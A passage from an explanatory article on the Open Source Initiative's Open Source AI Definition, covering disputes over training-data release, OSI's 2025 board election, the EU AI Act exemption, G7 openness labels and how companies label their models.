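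OSI also argues that the original Open Source Definition never required programs to be exactly reproducible. It only made this possible by requiring the source code. The comparison works for a model whose data anyone can obtain, but not for the hospital's model, because no outsider could attempt to reproduce it.

Another defence compares missing training data to the proprietary system libraries that some open source programs need. A critic in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* answered that people can run Emacs, an open source text editor, on Apple's macOS and still check how Emacs behaves. A model's output depends much more closely on its training data than Emacs's behaviour does on Apple's libraries.

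### Privacy, copyright and practicality

The best argument against mandatory release is that developers often have no right to publish their data. OSI cites privacy rules, protections for Indigenous knowledge, and copyright laws that permit training on a work but not sharing it. Copyright also expires at different times in different countries, so a developer may legally use a text that someone abroad cannot. The dispute over Pythia's dataset illustrates the risk of releasing training data. OSI wants open source developers to be able to train on the same kinds of data as their proprietary competitors.

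Kühn's own concern for artists complicates the case for mandatory release. He asked where the painters, novelists and musicians had been while OSI drafted the Definition. If developers had to publish their datasets, many would redistribute artists' work as well as train on it. They could avoid this by using only freely licensed works, which is Kühn's ideal, but they would have far less material.

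The FSF accepts that there can be "valid moral reasons" to withhold training data and gives medical records as an example. According to Cassel, the FSF concludes that using such a system may be "ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The FSF would still call the system nonfree, whereas OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine. Both organisations would let a hospital use such a model, and they disagree only over what to call it.

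The Free Software Foundation has kept to this position on data. Its monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), called OSI's definition "weak and sloppy". A 2026 Slashdot news item, *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, quotes the foundation as listing "complete training inputs" among what users need to control their computing. But the foundation's own criteria were unfinished when Kooyman and Siewicz presented their slides, which still listed as an open question whether using a model without available data is morally justifiable.

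The practical argument against a stricter rule is that hardly any useful system would meet it. OSI predicts that models trained only on open data would be a "tiny" niche. A participant in the *Training data access* thread expected little beyond toy examples and research models, arguing that nobody could train a good language model from scratch on freely licensed material alone. Bdeir warned that an "ideologically pristine kind of gold standard" could backfire if no developer met it.

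Some developers did publish their data. In a reply to *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a critic cited OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and StarCoder2. Cassel added a series of one-billion-parameter models from the chipmaker AMD, and a dataset from the French company Pleias with over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text. These examples disprove the claim that nobody could meet a data requirement. They are weaker evidence that a leading model could meet one, because AMD's models were small even by 2024 standards, and a published dataset can include texts that don't have a free licence.

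The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that recognises open technology for development, endorsed the Definition but planned to keep requiring open training data in its own standard. OSI does not object to others adding requirements. The alliance's choice suggests that a stricter standard can coexist with version 1.0, provided that people don't take "open source" to mean that the data is available.

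### The objection that it asks too much

Companies that release weights but don't disclose their data have the opposite complaint. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted at the launch that the rules would annoy Meta in particular. In slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), OSI quoted Meta's response that "There is no single open source AI definition". Meta would have to change more than its data policy to comply. Its Llama 3 licence, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

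The objection has some merit for developers who fear that a detailed list of sources will invite lawsuits or help competitors. But outsiders can hardly study how a model was made if its developer publishes neither the training data nor a proper account of it. If OSI had also dropped the data information requirement, "open source AI" would have meant little more than permissively licensed weights and some code.

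Perens told FOSS Force (2025), a news site, that most AI vendors had not accepted OSI as an authority, and that Meta was "the most glaring example". He had warned in 2024 that a separate definition for AI would lead to others, "maybe even one per company". Amanda Brock, the head of the British nonprofit OpenUK and a former OSI board member, told the same site that a report sponsored by Meta contained its own definitions of open source AI and open source software. She blamed this on OSI's decision to open the question.

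That is hard to prove, because Meta's use of the label came first. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*, which endorsed an earlier draft of the definition, already complained that Llama 3 was being promoted as open source. Brock would prefer to define openness separately for software, data and models, and OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" where it can.

### The white paper and Debian's postponed vote

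In 2025, OSI and Open Future followed the Paris workshop with a white paper on data governance, which OSI treated as a complement to the Definition, not a revision. Such work could increase the amount of data that developers may share, which would make a stricter rule more practical later. It is also relevant to a weakness that OSI admits in its treatment of public data: web pages disappear, and communities will need common standards and tools to preserve access to them.

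Open Future supported version 1.0, but its paper *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* calls for a compliance process that examines individual AI systems as well as their licences. After its difficult review of 13 systems, however, OSI had decided to approve only legal documents.

Debian came close to adopting a stricter rule. OSI had based its original Open Source Definition on Debian's guidelines for free software, so a ruling by Debian would have carried unusual weight. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), Zhou proposed that the project's developers vote to declare that models without their original training data or program fail those guidelines. Debian would then have had to keep such models out of "main", the core section of its software archive. Eight developers seconded the proposal in April 2025.

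Zhou withdrew Proposal A in May. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou explained that people with other views had not had time to write alternatives, and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Finding out would require scanning the whole archive for files that might contain a model. Johnston had told Cassel in 2024 that Debian had "already" rejected the Definition, but the withdrawal left the project without a formal decision.

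### The 2025 board election

Kühn had announced in October 2024 that he would run for OSI's board to get the Definition repealed and republished as recommendations. In 2025 he ran for a seat representing OSI's affiliate organisations, with Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat and a former OSI director, as his running mate. Their joint platform had four proposals, including repealing the Definition and changing the agreement that OSI's directors sign. FOSS Force (2025) reported that a third opponent of the Definition, Luke Faraone, ran for a seat representing individual members to avoid weakening Kühn's chances among the affiliates.

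The agreement required directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", even those they had opposed in private. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* quotes Fontana as calling this a "self-imposed gag order". The requirement conflicted with the reform platform, because a director elected on a promise to repeal the Definition could have argued for repeal inside the board but would have had to support the Definition in public until the board reversed its decision.

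After voting closed, but before telling candidates the results, OSI gave them 47 hours to sign the agreement. Kühn's *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) objects that OSI had never done this before. It adds that Tracy Hinds, then board chair, had told candidates at their orientation that they need not sign unless they won. Maffulli said OSI asked for signatures early because it had heard during the voting that some candidates might not intend to sign, although the agreement was mandatory.

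OSI then removed three candidates from the count. It explained in *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) that two had not signed the "current" agreement and one had returned it late. OSI did not name them, but a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025) identified them as Kühn, Fontana and Bentley Hensel. The title of Kühn's post and OSI's word "current" suggest that he signed a different version from the one OSI required.

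| Seats | Ballots | Empty ballots | Candidates counted | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates (2) | 48 | 1 | 4 | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle |
| Individual members (1) | 159 | 11 | 5 | McCoy Smith |

Voters ranked the candidates, so a vote for an excluded candidate could pass to the voter's next choice. The published totals therefore do not show how much support repeal had. OSI did not explain the empty ballots, some of which may have come from people who ranked only excluded candidates. In a July 2025 update to his post, Kühn complained that OSI was still withholding the full results.

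OSI may have excluded the candidates for the reason it gave, but it could have handled the election better. The results were advisory, so the board could have published a full count and then refused to seat anyone who would not sign. Instead, the late deadline kept the Definition's best-known opponents out of the tally. In April 2025 OSI acknowledged that it should check candidates' eligibility before voting begins. It also admitted that the election and the drafting of the Definition had shown that it needed better ways for people to give the board feedback.

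OSI did not hold a board election in spring 2026. According to LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026), OSI asked a working group to recommend by September a new way of choosing directors. OSI described its old elections as "performatively democratic", open to gaming and representative of only a small group. The last point is fair given how few ballots were cast, but the pause also took away members' most visible way to press for repeal.

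## Use in EU law and in labelling open-weights models

In 2023, OSI's partners urged it to hurry, partly because they feared that European regulators would define open source AI on their own. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before version 1.0 of OSI's definition appeared. The Act relaxes some rules for "free and open-source" models, and a model can qualify even if its developer releases no training data.

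### The exemption in the AI Act

The exemption applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of these models, and Article 54 adds a fifth for those based outside the EU.

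| Duty | Open source model | Open source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |

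According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the last two duties remain because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Developers of open source models must still publish the summary, using an official template, and respect rights holders' opt-outs.

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model if it matches the capabilities or impact of the most advanced ones. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but an open licence alone does not restore the exemption. Meta reports that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would have been over this threshold whatever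 its licence.

The exemption is therefore most useful to developers of small and medium-sized models, and it mainly saves them paperwork. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that wrongly rely on it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

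### The Commission's conditions

The Decoder's *Meta accused of open washing AI models clashing with open source purists* cites Kai Zenner, a policy adviser at the European Parliament, who noted that the EU's AI Act contains conflicting definitions of open source. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly settle what counts as open source under the Act. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

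The first condition is that the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require credit to the original developer and the same or comparable terms for redistribution. A licence fails the condition if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or, like Meta's Llama 3 licence, requires a separate licence above a certain number of users.

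The developer also may not charge for the model. The European Commission interprets charging broadly to include making businesses pay for a model that academics can use for free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. The developer may still offer optional paid services.

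Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The information about use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other systems. This requirement does not cover the training data or the training code.

| What the developer releases | Exempt under the AI Act? | Open source under version 1.0? |
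|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data, all under open licences | Yes, if the model is free of charge and has no systemic risk | Yes, if the developer also describes the data |
| Weights under a permissive licence, with no account of the data | Yes, on the same conditions, but the developer must still publish the training summary | No |
| Weights under a licence that restricts use | No, unless the restrictions are narrow safety terms | No |

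The main disagreement is over the second case. In the EU, a developer cannot lawfully withhold all information about its data, because the summary is compulsory. But version 1.0 requires more than a summary. The developer must provide the training code and enough detail about the data to build an equivalent system.

This difference affects companies that build on other people's models. If a model meets version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, they can read its training code and data description, so they lose little when its developer is excused from giving them documentation. With an exempt model that doesn't meet it, they may get neither. The Commission could hardly have added a data requirement in its guidelines, because the Act itself lists what an exempt developer must publish. Adding one would probably require amending the Act.

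A smaller difference is that the Commission accepts licence terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. OSI accepts no such terms, because the first freedom in its definition is to use a system for any purpose. The Commission's position is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of its own guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use except those on credit and redistribution terms.

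In other respects the EU test is stricter. Open source licences allow people to sell copies, and version 1.0 of OSI's Definition sets no limit on a model's size, so a developer could meet the Definition and still get no relief under the Act. The guidelines mention neither OSI nor its Definition.

### OSI's lobbying in Brussels

An April 2025 letter on openwashing is the best-known attempt to bring the Definition into EU law. OSI published it as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), and 31 members of the European Parliament signed it, 18 of them from the Socialists and Democrats. In its 2025 annual report, OSI says its role was to give members and their offices technical expertise.

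The letter complained that very large AI companies restricted the use of models they called open source and withheld code and information about training data. As an example of the restrictions, it cited Meta's requirement that a company that built a highly successful system on Llama negotiate a special licence. It also said that smaller firms could not assess a model's bias or its copyright and privacy risks without knowing how its developer had trained it. The signatories asked the Commission to rule that such systems were not open source under the Act and to follow international work on a definition, and they linked to OSI's definition in a footnote.

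Three months later, the Commission's guidelines resolved the first complaint by disqualifying licences with user thresholds, but they did not resolve the second. The letter may have helped, though the Commission also held a month-long public consultation in between, and requiring the most successful users to seek permission is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. OSI claims in its annual report that its expertise enabled policymakers to "legally challenge" openwashing. That is an exaggeration, since the letter was a request and started no legal proceedings.

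OSI had a clearer success with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Early drafts required developers to adopt acceptable use policies and prohibit certain uses. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, OSI explains that open source developers could not have complied, because the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. OSI adds that the restrictions would have been unenforceable, since later users could remove them. OSI objected to the first draft, saw no improvement in the second and then joined other organisations in writing to the drafting chairs. The third draft, in March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open source AI developers from having to prohibit certain downstream uses.

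Jordan Maris, OSI's policy analyst in Brussels, told an OSI town hall that lawmakers there were choosing between "only two visions" of open source AI, Meta's and the Definition. *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, which contains Maris's slides, also attributes to openwashers the argument that AI's dangers justify restrictions on use. The Commission's guidelines accept a limited version of that argument, so there was at least one other position available to lawmakers.

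Like OSI's other summaries, Maris's slides overstate the Definition by saying that developers must share all training data they legally and technically can. OSI also submitted formal feedback on the Definition to the Commission in 2025, but its annual report gives no details of what OSI asked for.

### EU policy in 2026 and the G7 labels

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the exemption unchanged. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, lists the rules for general-purpose models among the parts of the Act that stayed in place. The Commission's online text of Article 53, which incorporates changes up to 27 July, shows no amendment to the article.

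The European Commission had meanwhile set out a new open source policy in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). For software, it adopts OSI's Open Source Definition and refers to OSI-approved licences. The Commission also plans to support open source AI models, but the software definition does not cover training data. In a footnote, the Commission calls the French company Mistral's models "open-weight".

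OSI welcomed the strategy. *OSI welcomes the European Union's "Tech Sovereignty" package* compares 23 of OSI's requests with the Commission's response, but none of those requests is for recognition of the AI Definition. The strategy also does little for shared data. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* notes that the Commission left out digital commons other than code, although its earlier call for evidence had included data. Better public datasets would make it easier to train models whose data anyone could inspect.

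The more important text for AI came from the G7, a group of seven large economies. Its digital ministers approved a set of non-binding labels in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the G7 document over three months and took part in the negotiations. The Commission cited the document a few days later in its strategy, but only on the benefits of open source.

| Label | What the developer releases free of charge |
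|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, and all training data, under an open source licence |
| Open Source AI | The same, except that a description may replace data that the developer legally or technically cannot share |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and code for running the model, under an open source licence |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and code for running the model, under a licence that restricts use |

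The second label is close to OSI's Definition, and the G7's glossary follows the Definition's data requirements almost point by point. But the G7 text is stricter about release. A company that owns a dataset and could lawfully publish it must do so to call its model "Open Source AI", which is the rule that Maris had attributed to the Definition. The G7 text requires less description, because a developer needs to describe only the data that it does not release. A large dataset published without any explanation of its origins could therefore meet the G7's requirements but not OSI's.

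The AI Act's exemption for "free and open-source" models covers many that the G7 would call only "Open Weights AI".

RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, welcomed the G7 text as support for its view that AI openness has to be a spectrum, although source code is either open source or not. The two ideas are partly compatible, because the ministers ranked four degrees of openness instead of relying on one label, but reserved the term "open source" for the top two. A developer that withholds its training code does not qualify for the term.

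### What companies call their models

Companies have not settled on one label either. OpenAI called its two gpt-oss models "open-weight" when it released them in August 2025. This was accurate, since it had not released the training data, though it could have used the models' OSI-approved licence, Apache 2.0, to justify a broader claim of openness. Google calls its Gemma family "open models", which is vaguer, and the terms for Gemma 3, released in March 2025, ban certain uses.

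DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its R1 model as "fully open-source" in January 2025. It released the weights under the permissive MIT licence but did not release the training data or code. R1 therefore fails version 1.0 of the definition, although its licence meets the Commission's condition. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) calls its OLMo models "fully open" and publishes their data and training code. It seems to have concluded that people no longer take "open source" to mean that those parts are included.

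Meta has used the term "open source" most loosely. It called Llama 4 "open-weight" at its launch in April 2025 but continued to promote Llama as open source. A participant in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on OSI's forum, quoted a clause in the Llama 4 licence that denies people and companies based in the EU rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. According to The Decoder, Ai2's director, Ali Farhadi, praised Llama in 2024 but said that the models were "just not open source". Amanda Brock of OpenUK said in ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* that Llama did not meet any definition of open source, partly because its licence restricts commercial use.

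One theory is that Meta called Llama open source to get lighter treatment under the AI Act. The software developer Simon Willison discussed this theory in an April 2025 blog post, *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, noting that the Act has special rules for open source models but does not require them to meet OSI's standard. That would have been a reason to keep the label while the law was vague, but it became a poor reason in July 2025, when the Commission ruled out licences with user thresholds.

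The term "open weights" has become more common, especially at OpenAI and in official documents, but it has not replaced the older term "open source". The AI Act still uses "open source", and companies that release weights under an approved software licence have an obvious reason to do the same. The dispute over these companies' models is whether the licence is enough to make them open source.

### How many models comply

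Nobody has an authoritative count of models that meet the Definition, because OSI does not certify AI systems. Its 2024 review found five that passed. In the slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall*, OSI said that "None of the top commercial releases" fitted the Definition. That leaves out research projects such as OLMo, so it does not mean that no model complied.

Independent assessors mostly measure how much developers disclose. The European Open Source AI Index, for example, compares how open different models are. Andreas Liesenfeld, who wrote about misleading claims of openness in *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (2024), works on the index. In December 2025 the index's team judged that the Mistral 3 family filled a gap for powerful European models but failed "to set a new standard for openness". A few months later the Commission's strategy presented Mistral as a European success and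 a sovereign alternative to closed systems. Both judgements can be right, since the Commission was interested in who controls the technology rather than in how much its developer discloses.

The index has also criticised older models, describing BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as "the original sin" of openwashing in this field. OSI's volunteers passed T5, another Google model. The verdicts do not conflict, since the models and their training data differ, but they show that a developer's reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular model complies.

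### The Digital Public Goods Alliance and US policy

The Digital Public Goods Alliance endorsed the Definition but planned to keep requiring open training data in its own standard. At the launch, the head of its secretariat, Liv Marte Nordhaug, promised to "build on this foundational work" when updating the standard for AI, according to the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Release of the Industry’s First Open Source AI Definition* (2024). In 2025, OSI and the alliance worked on a presentation at the United Nations about the Definition and how AI systems fit the alliance's standard. There is no sign in OSI's annual report that the alliance had dropped its data requirement.

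In the United States, OSI has presented the Definition to policymakers, but it has not been adopted in policy. In joint comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, OSI and the Apereo Foundation, which supports open source software in education, drew attention to the work on defining open source AI. The plan, published in July 2025, encouraged "open-source and open-weight" models together and described both as models that anyone can download and modify. That description did not mention the dispute over training data. OSI also commented on the government's AI research strategy and wrote a guide to AI and open source for federal and state policymakers.

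### The 2026 fellowship

In its 2025 slides, OSI called version 1.0 of the Definition "a conversation starter" and planned for a working group to record major problems that year and for OSI to fix them by the last quarter of 2026. In June 2026, OSI announced a slower and broader effort, a two-year fellowship with Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) writes in *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* that feedback since 2024 had convinced it that it needed a program "inclusive of but broader than" the Definition. The fellow will organise workshops on the Definition's effects and possible revisions, and will track where AI laws around the world agree with or depart from the Definition. OSI has set no date for a new version.

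The first fellow is Gabriel Toscano, a technologist and policy researcher with a master's degree from Duke. In 2025 he was OSI's first US policy intern, working under Katie Steen-James, who is now his mentor on the program, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship*. His experience should help him start quickly, but he won't satisfy critics who wanted an outsider to examine the Definition.

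The launch sponsors are Red Hat, Amazon Web Services, Google, Automattic and Mozilla. The Sloan Foundation is not among them. OSI's announcement does not include the amounts they gave. Google and Amazon also donated to the original drafting process. Both develop AI models, so they have a direct interest in how OSI revises the rules for calling a model open source.
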